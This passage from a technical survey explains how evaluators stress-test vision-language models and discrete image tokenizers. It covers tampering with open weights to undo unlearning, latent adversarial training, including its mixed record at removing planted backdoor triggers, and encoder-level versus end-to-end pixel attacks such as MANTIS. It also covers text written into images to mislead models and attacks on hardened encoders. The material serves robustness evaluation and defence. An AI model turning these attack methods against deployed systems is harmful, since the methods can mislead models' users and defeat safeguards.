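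If a product's users can send only prompts or images, a failure found by perturbing the model's internal representations is a reason to search harder for inputs that cause the same failure. These tests probably add less for images than for text, because evaluators can already use gradients to optimize the pixels directly.

### Testing against someone who holds the weights

When a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone can retrain the model or replace its internal representations with any vectors they choose. Such tampering is then an ordinary attack, so a failure it causes counts even without an input that has the same effect.

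Testing unlearning only with input attacks can be badly misleading. Representation rerouting, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues scored highest, cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, close to chance. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, one step recovered more than 25 points.

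One method, TAR, resisted tampering much better, with accuracy reaching only 36% under the strongest attack, but its models often struggled to write fluently. An evaluator who reported only tamper resistance would have ranked a barely usable model first, so the report also needs a measure of general ability.

*TamperBench* (2026) builds this into a common framework that runs a range of tampering attacks and defences, then scores both harmfulness and usefulness. Standard settings should make it easier to compare defences whose developers each chose their own attacks. Evaluators should still add adaptive attacks to the fixed set.

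These experiments concern text. For an open vision-language model, the evaluator would also need to check whether feeding vectors directly into the language model bypasses refusals that hold for typed requests.

### Training on altered representations

Developers can also use altered representations as training examples. In latent adversarial training, or LAT, the developer repeatedly finds a harmful change to a hidden layer and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. With e for the layers before the change, h for those after it and y for the correct answer, the aim is to choose weights that

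minimise the average of: max L( h(e(x) + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to the input x. Casper and colleagues instead perturb a hidden layer during training, although they state that their threat model excludes an attacker who can reach that layer. They hope to protect the model against unforeseen input attacks, and they test the model on such attacks.

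Researchers compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on inputs over many runs of an image classifier, plotting accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under 18 attacks not used in either kind of training. The improvement in the area under the curve of best trade-offs was 68% larger for LAT. For a text classifier tested on human-written examples, LAT's advantage was only 1.1%. The researchers also searched for the layer where LAT worked best, so LAT had more chances to do well than input training did.

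In one of two experiments with Llama-2-7B, however, input training (here on word embeddings) removed planted triggers better than LAT did. Under some settings, either kind of training entrenched the triggers further. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable overall and harder to configure. A later paper, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), describes a targeted version of LAT, which directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours instead of raising the loss in general.

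### Does training on unrealistic changes protect against real ones?

LAT can help even though many of its training examples correspond to no input. Researchers in computer security have tested more directly when training on unrealistic examples helps. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models on unrealistic examples and then ran attacks that respect the rules of each domain. Training on unrealistic examples could save a lot of time, since for Windows malware PGD takes 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack takes 45.3 seconds.

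The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | Unrealistic training examples | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Misspelt words | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | Misspelt words | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | PGD on features | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | PGD on features | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

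Unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many didn't help in the text or malware tests.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example. For botnets, the attacks moved examples in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For malware, the similarity was 0.39, and the realistic attack moved examples much further. But direction can't be the whole explanation, because similarity was also about 0.9 for text, where the protection was only partial. The misspelt text examples covered a smaller region than those made by replacing words with synonyms.

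The 100% botnet result is also less reassuring than it seems. The realistic attack used still alters features, though under rules that keep them valid, and the test didn't generate real traffic.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found a similar split among detectors of malicious PDF files. Training on altered feature vectors worked for detectors that use a file's content and metadata, but not for those that use its structure. They then identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the file's malicious function. When they held these features fixed during training, the method also worked for the structural detectors.

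Hardening a model with one realistic attack can leave it vulnerable to others. When Tong and colleagues trained detectors on one attack that produced working PDF files, the detectors withstood that attack but were fragile against other realistic ones. Detectors trained on feature changes, with the conserved features held fixed, did well against all of them. The results in the last column of the table above therefore seem somewhat optimistic, because the model usually faces the same attack it trained on. For the film reviews, though, training on one synonym attack also raised accuracy under another, from 12.22% to 27.51%.

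An image encoder has no obvious conserved features. A developer could instead record how pixel attacks move its vectors and restrict the perturbations used in training to similar directions. Testing whether this helps requires end-to-end attacks on the finished model.

### Checking whether an input can reproduce the failure

After a direct attack succeeds, the evaluator can run the search for an allowed photograph whose vectors come close to the failing ones. If z is the original representation, z* the failing one and x + δ the best photograph found, a useful measure of the remaining distance is

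ρ = ‖e(p(x + δ)) − z*‖ / ‖z − z*‖.

A ρ of 0 means an exact match, and 1 means the search got no closer than the original photograph. The evaluator should compute ρ from the saved file, not from the attack code's numbers, and ask the system the original question again.

| Remaining distance | Does the system still fail? | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | An input within the budget causes the failure |
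| Small | No | The failure depends on details that this photograph doesn't reproduce |
| Large | Yes | An input within the budget causes a failure, perhaps for another reason |
| Large | No | The failure remains unconfirmed |

What counts as a small distance depends on the system, so it is better to report the distances than to count the photographs that fall below an arbitrary threshold.

A large remaining distance could also come from a poor search. To test the search, the evaluator can make a random change to the photograph within the budget, save the vectors it produces, and run the search from the original photograph with those vectors as the target. The changed photograph is a known match, so if the search can't get close to these vectors either, its failure on the adversarial ones is weak evidence that no input produces them. The random change should move the vectors about as far as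 the direct attack did, where the budget allows it, because nearby targets may be easier to recover.

Suppose a system answers 200 questions correctly, and a direct attack on its internal representations makes it fail on 160 of them. A search then finds input files that also cause a wrong answer on 31 of those 160. This shows that inputs can cause failures on at least 31 of the 200 questions, or 15.5%. Whether inputs can cause the other 129 failures remains unknown.

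In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) make the altered features of tabular data more realistic before anyone builds the corresponding object. Their system learns rules from a dataset, attacks the features and then adjusts the result to satisfy the rules. For example, if every link on a web page is empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites. They count an attack as a feasible success only if it fools the classifier and obeys the rules. In a test on phishing pages, attackers could turn these examples into real pages more successfully than examples from earlier methods.

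Such rules catch many impossible examples, but a set of features can obey all of them and still match no real page. Similarly, an image representation can look statistically normal and still match no real image.

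## Attacking the encoder or attacking the final answer

If an evaluator causes a failure by altering the photograph itself, the altered photograph is an input that reproduces the failure. The evaluator still has to choose between a loss on the encoder's output and a loss on the final answer. An ideal end-to-end attack would succeed at least as often as an encoder-level one, but real end-to-end attacks sometimes succeed much less often.

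### Three losses for the same pixels

In *FusionAudit*, Zhang and colleagues add a third white-box attack, MANTIS, to Vis-PGD and End-PGD. The three differ only in their loss.

| Attack | What the search does | Models the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Vis-PGD | Lowers the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original photographs | Encoder only |
| End-PGD | Lowers the probability of the correct answer, summed over all its tokens | The whole system |
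| MANTIS | Raises one wrong token and lowers the correct one, at the first place where the two answers differ | The whole system |

For MANTIS, the evaluator fixes a correct and a wrong answer before the search starts. If t* is the first position at which they differ, the attack solves

maximise over δ: log P(wrong token at t*) − log P(correct token at t*).

Suppose the correct answer is "a red bus" and the wrong one is "a blue bus". End-PGD can improve its score by making "a" or "bus" less likely, without affecting the colour. MANTIS targets only the likelihood of "blue" relative to "red".

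A second advantage of the MANTIS loss is that, unlike End-PGD's, it doesn't flatten out when the model is almost certain of "red". A language model gives every token a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a common total. The MANTIS loss subtracts one log probability from another, so that total cancels and only the difference between the two raw scores remains.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to concentrating on one token, but their results suggest that the steadier gradient probably matters too. Of the questions that the newest group of models first answered correctly, 24.6% withstood both other attacks but not MANTIS. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the figure was 36.4%. A one-word answer gives End-PGD few tokens to spread its optimization over, so concentrating on one token should make less difference there.

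### Results on 18 models

The audit covers 18 open-weight models and 1,500 questions, with 500 each from ChartQA (charts), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MME (mostly artworks and photographs of celebrities). Every attack has a budget of 8/255 and takes 40 steps. Success rates count only questions the model answered correctly before the attack.

The models fall into three groups. In projector-based models such as LLaVA-1.5, a small module connects a separately trained encoder to a language model. Shallow-fusion models were trained at large scale on images and text together, but their visual vectors still enter the language model only once, at the start. In deep-fusion models, visual features enter at several layers or share the network with text from the first layer. The table gives each group's mean as a percentage.

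| Group | Models | Accuracy before attack | Vis-PGD | End-PGD | MANTIS | Broken by MANTIS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector-based | 4 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 69.0 | 88.8 | 15.2 |
| Shallow fusion | 7 | 68.4 | 40.7 | 54.2 | 73.7 | 17.6 |
| Deep fusion | 7 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 39.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |

The choice of loss affects measured robustness most for the newer models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate is 9.0% with Vis-PGD, 41.6% with End-PGD and 56.6% with MANTIS, using the same budget and number of steps.

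Models with deep fusion tend to resist attacks on their encoder better, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because fusion level varies together with model family, size and training data. The results for individual models show that this problem is serious. Six of the seven deep-fusion models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and Vis-PGD succeeds on 9.0% to 12.1% of questions for those six. It succeeds on 50.1% for the seventh, Google's Gemma4-E4B. The shallow-fusion models Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also resist it fairly well, at 13.3% to 19.4%. Low rates seem to go with recent Qwen models, whatever their type of fusion.

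The yes-or-no questions may also make Vis-PGD less effective. If an attack only makes the picture unrecognisable, the model has to guess, and a guess between yes and no is right about half the time. End-PGD and MANTIS instead push the model towards the wrong answer. The effect is probably largest for LLaVA-1.5, because it answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly before the attack, and many of the questions it got right must have been the easier MME ones.

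A shortcut may have weakened the attacks on some models. When a model ran out of memory at the image's full size, the researchers computed the perturbation on a smaller copy, enlarged it and added it to the original. They therefore computed the gradient on a different image from the one the model received.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether MANTIS's search was too short. Going from 40 to 50 steps raised its mean success by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the group, and results varied little between random starts. These checks don't show whether End-PGD had enough steps.

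### When the encoder-level attack wins

On four models, Vis-PGD succeeded more often than End-PGD. The gap was largest on DeepSeek-VL-7B (79.2% against 58.0%), followed by Qwen-VL-Chat (71.8% against 62.2%). It was small on Gemma4-E4B (50.1% against 46.7%) and Gemma3-12B (38.1% against 35.7%).

The published figures also give a minimum for how many failures End-PGD missed. On DeepSeek-VL-7B, MANTIS broke 96.3% of the questions, including 13.5% that neither Vis-PGD nor End-PGD had broken. The remaining 82.8% must have failed under at least one of those two attacks. End-PGD accounts for at most 58.0%, so Vis-PGD broke at least 24.8% of the questions that End-PGD left intact. The same calculation gives at least 17.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

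All of those photographs were within End-PGD's budget, and an end-to-end search could have found them. An evaluator who ran only End-PGD and reported a 58.0% success rate would have measured the attack's limits more than the model's. End-PGD fell short because of its loss function. A gradient through the whole system can be useful, since MANTIS also uses one and broke 96.3% and 93.3% of the questions on these two models.

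When an encoder-level attack does better than the end-to-end attack, the evaluator should try another end-to-end loss and also restart the search from the encoder-level attack's photographs. Reporting only the lower end-to-end figure because it measures the whole system would be a mistake.

The choice of attack can also change how models rank. Gemma3-12B is the second most robust of the 18 models under End-PGD but would be eleventh under MANTIS alone. Zhang and colleagues compare the End-PGD ranking with one based on all their attacks together, where Gemma3-12B comes seventh and eight models move by at least three places. The two rankings still broadly agree, with a correlation of 0.837, but a buyer choosing among the top few models could easily pick a different one depending on the ranking.

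### Locating the failure by restoring layers

Zhang and colleagues used layer restoration to find where in the language model the wrong answer becomes established. For each model, they took up to 40 of End-PGD's successes and ran each altered photograph through the system again, replacing the internal states of the language model's first layers with those the original photograph had produced. They tried different depths and counted a failure as recovered if any depth restored the correct answer.

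Restoration recovered 92.2% of failures in projector-based models, 62.6% in shallow-fusion models and 25.6% in deep-fusion models. Within the Qwen family, recovery was 70.4% for shallow-fusion models and 21.3% for deep-fusion models. The test covers 16 models. It excludes Qwen-VL-Chat and DeepSeek-VL-7B, the two models on which the encoder-level attack had its largest lead, because their older code doesn't allow such replacements.

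Zhang and colleagues consider the low recovery in deep-fusion models consistent with visual features re-entering the computation after the early layers. That plausibly explains part of the effect, but it can't explain why restoration fails in more than a third of cases in shallow-fusion models, where visual vectors enter only once.

Once restoration reaches the last layer, the model computes its first word from the same state that the original photograph produced, so one-word answers should recover in any architecture. The low figures suggest that restoration stopped earlier or missed part of the perturbation. They are weak evidence about which component a developer should repair.

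### Adding up the failures of several attacks

Suppose a system answers 200 questions correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 60 of them, attack B breaks 90, and 45 questions appear in both lists. The number of different questions broken is

60 + 90 − 45 = 105,

or 52.5% of the 200. This is the union of the failures. Fifteen of them are exclusive to A and 45 are exclusive to B. An evaluator who reported only the stronger attack would give 45%. Even 52.5% is a lower bound on the true risk, because nobody has shown that the other 95 questions are safe. If a third attack breaks 80 questions, 70 of them already on the list, the union rises to 115, or 57.5%.

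Two attacks with nearly equal success rates can succeed on different questions. On Qwen3.5-9B, End-PGD succeeds on 38.3% of questions and MANTIS on 39.2%, but 14.3% of questions fail only under MANTIS, so the three attacks together break at least 38.3 + 14.3 = 52.6%. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MANTIS succeeds less often than End-PGD (59.5% against 66.6%), but 13.0% of questions still fail only under MANTIS.

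*FusionAudit*'s own summary figure is also a union, but besides changes to pixel values within 8/255, it includes two attacks that write a wrong answer into the picture. Typo-Evid pastes the text on top, while Nat-Evid uses an image editor to make it look like part of the scene, for instance as a note on a chart.

Pasted text misled deep-fusion models on only 13.2% of questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked these models to read the text, they could in 81.0% of cases, but they rarely adopted it as their answer. The blended text misled them on 28.2% of questions. To check that the editor hadn't damaged the evidence, the researchers covered the inserted text with a black patch in 100 pictures that had misled Qwen3-VL-8B, and the model then answered correctly on 98 of them.

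The mean union, which counts a failure if any of the five attacks causes one, is 97.0% for projector-based models, 88.4% for shallow fusion and 75.6% for deep fusion. An evaluator testing a claim about robustness at 8/255 should take the union of only the three pixel attacks.

Random errors accumulate in a union of attacks. If a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time when asked again about the unaltered photograph, five attacks that have no effect would together appear to break almost 10% of the questions. The evaluator can estimate this effect by asking about the original photograph as many times as there are attacks. The union's success rate also applies only to an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, perhaps by rehearsing on a copy of the system. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback gets only the success rate of the attack they pick.

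### What an encoder-level attack needs and costs

*VEAttack* uses almost the same loss as Vis-PGD. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and the image, but not the question, the correct answer or the language model. Most of its experiments use CLIP and measure captions with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human-written ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 115.5 on unaltered photographs.

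Even among attacks on the encoder, the results depend heavily on which vectors are attacked and which distance is used. With a budget of 4/255, disturbing CLIP's summary vector lowers the caption score to 25.5, while disturbing the patch vectors that LLaVA uses lowers it to 7.1. If the attack on the patch vectors uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score stays at 39.6. An evaluator who chose the wrong vectors or distance could conclude that the encoder is much more robust than it is.

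*VEAttack* also offers a proof that the disturbance reaches the language model. For a linear projector, the change in the projected vectors is at least σ times the change in the encoder's output, where σ is the projector's smallest singular value. The paper reports a measured σ of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the proof doesn't strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them. A change that reaches the language model may also leave the answer unchanged.

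On the captioning dataset, VEAttack took 8.5 hours with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100 steps. The estimated times were 25.5 hours for APGD, an end-to-end attack that adjusts its own step size, and 41.9 hours for an ensemble of end-to-end attacks. VEAttack was therefore about five times as fast as the ensemble. The paper's reported eightfold speedup comes from a VEAttack run with twice the budget and half the steps.

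VEAttack also damaged captions more than APGD did, leaving a score of 7.1 compared with 13.1. The ensemble lowered the score to 3.1, so APGD again did worse than VEAttack because it was a weak end-to-end attack.

The clearest advantage of attacking the encoder is that the altered photographs also damage performance on other tasks. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores after each attack, and lower scores mean more damage. VQAv2 and OK-VQA are sets of questions about photographs.

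| Attack optimised on | Captions (115.5 before) | VQAv2 (74.5 before) | OK-VQA (58.9 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, end-to-end (APGD) | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2, end-to-end (APGD) | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA, end-to-end (APGD) | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder output only (VEAttack) | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both sets of questions, the end-to-end attack does the most damage when it optimises for that same set. VEAttack comes second each time but uses the same altered photograph for both sets, which suits an attacker who can't predict the question. The comparison doesn't include an end-to-end attack that optimises for several tasks at once, which would be a fairer baseline.

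The photographs work much less well on other encoders. With a large perturbation budget of 16/255, images made using the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2, another vision-language model, cut that model's caption score to 9.1, but LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 114.5. An evaluator should therefore confirm which encoder a product uses before drawing conclusions from a failed attack.

### Attacks on shared embedding spaces

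CLIP and similar models embed images and text in a shared space. Image search with these models compares the embeddings directly, so the encoder's output is the last learned representation before the ranking. An attack on the encoder is therefore very close to an attack on the final answer.

*CoGA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attacks both the image and the text in a shared embedding space. It first alters the image so that its embedding moves away from those of the original image and the caption. It then replaces words in the text with others that keep the meaning similar but move the text's embedding further from the altered image's. The attacker needs the image and text encoders, but no later stage.

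On image and caption retrieval with the Flickr30K dataset, the attack's mean success rate over several measures was 85.19% for CLIP and 90.19% for ALBEF, an older vision-language model. ALBEF also handles tasks that need further processing after the encoders, and the attack succeeded less often on all of them. Its success rate was 66.86% for answering questions about pictures, 36.51% for judging whether a picture supports a statement, and 19.29% to 30.98% for finding a described object, depending on the set of pictures.

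Much of the attack's success on questions comes from changing the question's text. On ALBEF, a text-only attack succeeds on 60.26% of questions, while PGD on the image alone succeeds on 41.30%. An evaluator concerned about attackers who can alter only the image needs the image-only figure.

Changing the encoder removes most of the effect here too. Wu and colleagues made image-text pairs on one version of CLIP and tested them on four others. Mean success on Flickr30K fell from 85.19% to between 8.44% and 12.64%. They also report weaker results on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The method also works on sound if its encoders are replaced, and it succeeded on more than 30% of questions put to Pengi, an audio-language model.

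Wu and colleagues expect some attackers to reach an encoder through a commercial service that returns embeddings. However, their image attack uses gradients, which embeddings alone don't provide. The attacker would need to recognise the encoder and download it, or search by repeated queries, which would be much less efficient.

### Attacking the projector

An attacker can also compute the loss one stage after the encoder. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with the Q-Former, a projector that summarises an image in 32 vectors, in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*. They use a version that its developers had trained on images and captions but not yet fitted to a language model. The attack makes the vectors match a caption the attacker chooses, and adds a loss on the encoder.

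The attacker doesn't need the victim's projector or language model. In the tests on open models, however, the attack used the same vision encoder as the victim, so it requires more knowledge than the label "black-box" suggests. The attack runs for 200 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares its success with that of the best rival attack that didn't use the projector. A language model judged whether the victim's caption matched the target.

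| Victim model | Has a Q-Former? | Best rival | With projector loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | No | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | No | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The gain is usually larger when the victim has the same type of projector, but some gain remains when it doesn't. These targeted rates aren't comparable with *FusionAudit*'s, where any wrong answer counts as a success.

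Some attackers want to avoid changing the answers to other questions because that gives the attack away. Cao and colleagues add a term that keeps the vectors unrelated to the target close to their original values. On BLIP-2, this version produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer to the target question in 83.3% of cases, while the model still answered 85.2% of unrelated questions correctly. The strongest rival attack succeeded on the target in 81.7% of cases but left only 60.9% of the unrelated answers correct. An evaluator who checks only for a general collapse in accuracy could miss the more selective attack.

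### Does a hardened encoder protect the whole model?

Many products reuse the same few encoders, so hardening the encoder once is an attractive defence. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues published FARE, a robust version of CLIP. They trained CLIP further on adversarial images, without labels, to keep the summary vector of an altered picture close to the one the original CLIP gives the unaltered picture. A developer can then replace CLIP with FARE. TeCoA, an earlier robust version, was trained with the text of the correct labels.

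*VEAttack* tests both encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 8/255, twice the one used in their training. The table gives caption scores.

| Encoder in the model | Unaltered photographs | Images made on CLIP | Images made on TeCoA | Images made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

A hardened encoder clearly helps. Under direct attack, the model with FARE still scores 48.6, while the ordinary model drops to 3.7. However, the model with FARE scores lower than the ordinary model on unaltered photographs.

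But the figure of 48.6 is too favourable. Images made on TeCoA reduce LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, so the direct attack on FARE missed failures within its budget. The same happens in OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, where FARE scores 36.4 under images made on FARE and 22.6 under images made on TeCoA. On this evidence, FARE's lead over TeCoA under attack disappears in LLaVA, where FARE scores 25.1 and TeCoA 25.3.

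The table also shows that images made on ordinary CLIP barely affect a hardened model, so an evaluator shouldn't use them to test one. Images made on a hardened encoder carry over better to ordinary models. With a budget of 16/255, images made on FARE cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 8.9, while those made on CLIP cut it to 55.2. *VEAttack* suggests that a robust encoder forces the search to make larger changes to what the picture appears to show, and that these changes also affect other encoders.

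None of these attacks uses a loss on the answer, so even the lower scores may overstate robustness. Hardening reduces how far the encoder's vectors move, but a small movement can still change the answer if the language model is sensitive to movement in that direction. Only an attack that accounts for the language model searches for such a direction. FARE's training also focuses on the summary vector, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors.

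Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tries two further approaches. The first takes an encoder that was adversarially trained at large scale from the start and trains the multimodal model around it in the ordinary way. The second adds adversarial training of the assembled model. An evaluator can compare the two versions to measure how much protection the encoder provides by itself, as long as they run new end-to-end attacks against each version.

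Malik also randomly transforms each image before passing it to an unhardened model. Against attackers who can't see inside the model, this raises performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This shows that those particular perturbations are fragile. An attacker who expects the transformations can average the loss over them during the search, so the defence needs testing against that attack before anyone treats it as a substitute for a hardened encoder.

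Hardening can also make a model worse on pictures that nobody has optimised. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, six robust versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on two sets of real photographs. They averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary pictures that classifiers often get wrong, and 31.6% on RTA-100, in which each object has a misleading written label stuck to it. A supplier can print a label without being able to compute a gradient, so an evaluation of a hardened encoder should include such pictures as well as attacks within 8/255.

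## Systems that turn images into discrete tokens

LLaVA-1.5 passes on its encoder's vectors without rounding them, so a small change to a photograph slightly changes the numbers the language model receives. A discrete tokenizer instead replaces each vector with the nearest entry from a finite codebook. This lets a language model produce images as well as read them, by generating a sequence of codebook entries that a decoder turns into an image. The rounding also changes what a small perturbation can do and how an evaluator should search for one.

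### Rounding to the nearest code

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, which the quantiser rounds to the nearest codebook entry, 0 or 1. If an attack moves the output from 0.10 to 0.40, the later stages are unaffected because both values round to 0. A smaller shift, from 0.45 to 0.55, changes the token from 0 to 1, so the change that reaches the later stages is ten times as large as the change in the encoder's output.

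Real tokenizers do this with vectors. For an encoder output h and codes e₁ to e_K, the token is

q = the k that minimises ‖h − eₖ‖.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues attack several such systems in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. TiTok represents a 256-by-256-pixel image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 vectors. UniTok uses eight codebooks side by side, each with 4,096 short vectors.

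Researchers hoped early on that rounding would work as a defence. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) proved, for codebooks of pixel colours, that a fixed codebook guarantees no robustness without further assumptions, because values may lie right next to a boundary. *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (2022) takes half the average distance between neighbouring codes as the shift a quantiser can absorb. In the example, this shift is 0.5, which is right for an output of exactly 0, but an output of 0.45 flips after a shift of just over 0.05.

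*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) rounded agents' observations to entries in a codebook. It found that larger codebooks gave less protection against attacks, while codebooks that were too small risked losing detail the agent needed. *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (2026) reports that rebuilding an image's features from discrete ones brings attacked and clean images much closer together. Its method also includes adversarial training, so its overall robustness can't be credited to the rounding alone.

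The spacing of the codes also determines how much a flip matters. With codes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a shift of 0.1 always flips the token, but the later stages receive a value only 0.1 away from the original. An attack could flip every token and do little harm.

### Attacking the vectors before they are rounded

Rounding gives PGD no useful gradient, so an end-to-end attack needs a substitute such as the straight-through estimator. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also try an encoder-level attack that stops just before the quantiser:

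maximise over δ: Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here hᵢ is the vector that becomes token i. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but no label, question, codebook or language model. On three classifiers built on different tokenizers, this attack did almost as much damage as an end-to-end attack, except at small budgets.

The exception can be large. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 2/255. The FuseLIP model uses TiTok and embeds images and text together. UniTok-MLLM connects UniTok to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes.

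| System and test | No attack | Label-free attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, Imagenette | 93.6 | 70.5 | 2.6 |
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| UniTok-MLLM, VQAv2 | 73.2 | 43.9 | 14.4 |
| UniTok-MLLM, OK-VQA | 59.6 | 27.5 | 2.1 |

Part of the gap comes from search effort, because the end-to-end column uses ensembles of attacks and the label-free column uses only one. But an evaluator who ran only the label-free attack on FuseLIP would conclude that it withstands most changes of this size, when it withstands almost none.

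An attacker can also use the label-free attack to seek a particular result. If the attacker pulls the vectors towards those of a second picture, the language model may describe that picture instead. In one example at 4/255, UniTok-MLLM described a photograph of a train as a panda looking out of a zoo enclosure. The paper shows a few such cases but gives no success rate.

### A better gradient through the codebook

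The straight-through estimator's gradient contains no information about where the codes lie. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, replace the nearest code with a weighted average of all codes during the search. Code j gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(−‖h − eⱼ‖²/τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖h − eₖ‖²/τ).

The temperature τ controls how much weight the nearest code gets in the average. With codes at 0 and 1, an encoder output of 0.10 gives an average of 0.31 at τ = 1, and moving the output towards the boundary raises that average steadily. At τ = 0.1, the average is about 0.0003 and hardly responds to small changes in the output. The attack therefore starts with a temperature near 1 and lowers it to 0.1, so that the average approaches real rounding. The evaluator scores the finished attack on the real quantiser.

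The tested systems pass speech through a neural codec before a recogniser transcribes it. The codec rounds the signal in stages, with each codebook encoding the error left by the previous one. When the attack ignored the codec, a medium number of codebooks gave the fewest transcription errors. The soft-codebook attack largely removed that advantage, and the usual straight-through attack had made the codecs look more robust than they were. The soft-codebook attack used the same temperature schedule for every codec, so tuning it for each codec might cause even more errors.

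Image tokenizers should be tested the same way. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the straight-through estimator for their end-to-end attacks on FuseLIP and UniTok classification. The choice of estimator matters little for the original tokenizers, because those attacks already break them, but it could inflate the robustness scores of hardened tokenizers.

### Hardening the tokenizer alone

Bhagwatkar and colleagues make a tokenizer more robust by adapting the training method behind FARE, the robust version of CLIP. They apply the method to the tokenizer's vectors before rounding and use the label-free attack to create the altered training images. The codebook and all later models stay fixed. Training takes one pass through ImageNet.

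The table shows FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette for different training radii (the perturbation budget used during training). Both attack columns use end-to-end attacks.

| Training radius | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tokenizer) | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 91.8% | 63.6% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 89.6% | 69.0% | 48.8% |
| 12/255 | 87.0% | 71.4% | 51.0% |
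| 16/255 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 50.0% |

At a radius of 8/255, performance falls by 4 percentage points on ordinary photographs and rises by more than 66 points under the smaller attack. The benefit extends to language models. UniTok-MLLM's average score on three question sets rises from 10.0% to 47.1% under attack at 2/255, but falls from 66.9% to 59.1% without an attack.

The label-free attack makes the hardened tokenizers look far more robust than the end-to-end attack does. For UniTok trained at 8/255 and attacked with a budget of 4/255, ImageNet accuracy is 61.5% under the label-free attack and 23.6% under the end-to-end attack. The first figure is higher than the 58.3% reported without any attack. On the hardened TiTok, the label-free attack changed none of the 128 tokens. A model that receives only tokens gives the same answer to the same tokens, so each successful end-to-end attack must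 have changed at least one. The label-free attack did not find those changes, perhaps because the developers had trained the tokenizer against it.

Adversarially training a whole classifier, including the tokenizer, worked better on the task used in training, with 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette at 2/255 compared with 64.4% for tokenizer-only training. But when the researchers put that tokenizer into FuseLIP, accuracy on unaltered images in a retrieval task was only 31.8%, compared with 60.6% or 69.2% for the original FuseLIP, depending on its size. The comparison table seems to mix figures from the two sizes, which makes small differences unreliable but can't explain a drop this large.

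### Two ways to use the same tokens

A hospital's software can decode tokens back into a picture and classify the picture, or it can classify the tokens directly. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, call these the reconstruction path and the token path. They tested both on 256 chest X-rays, 256 photographs of the retina and 256 photographs of skin lesions.

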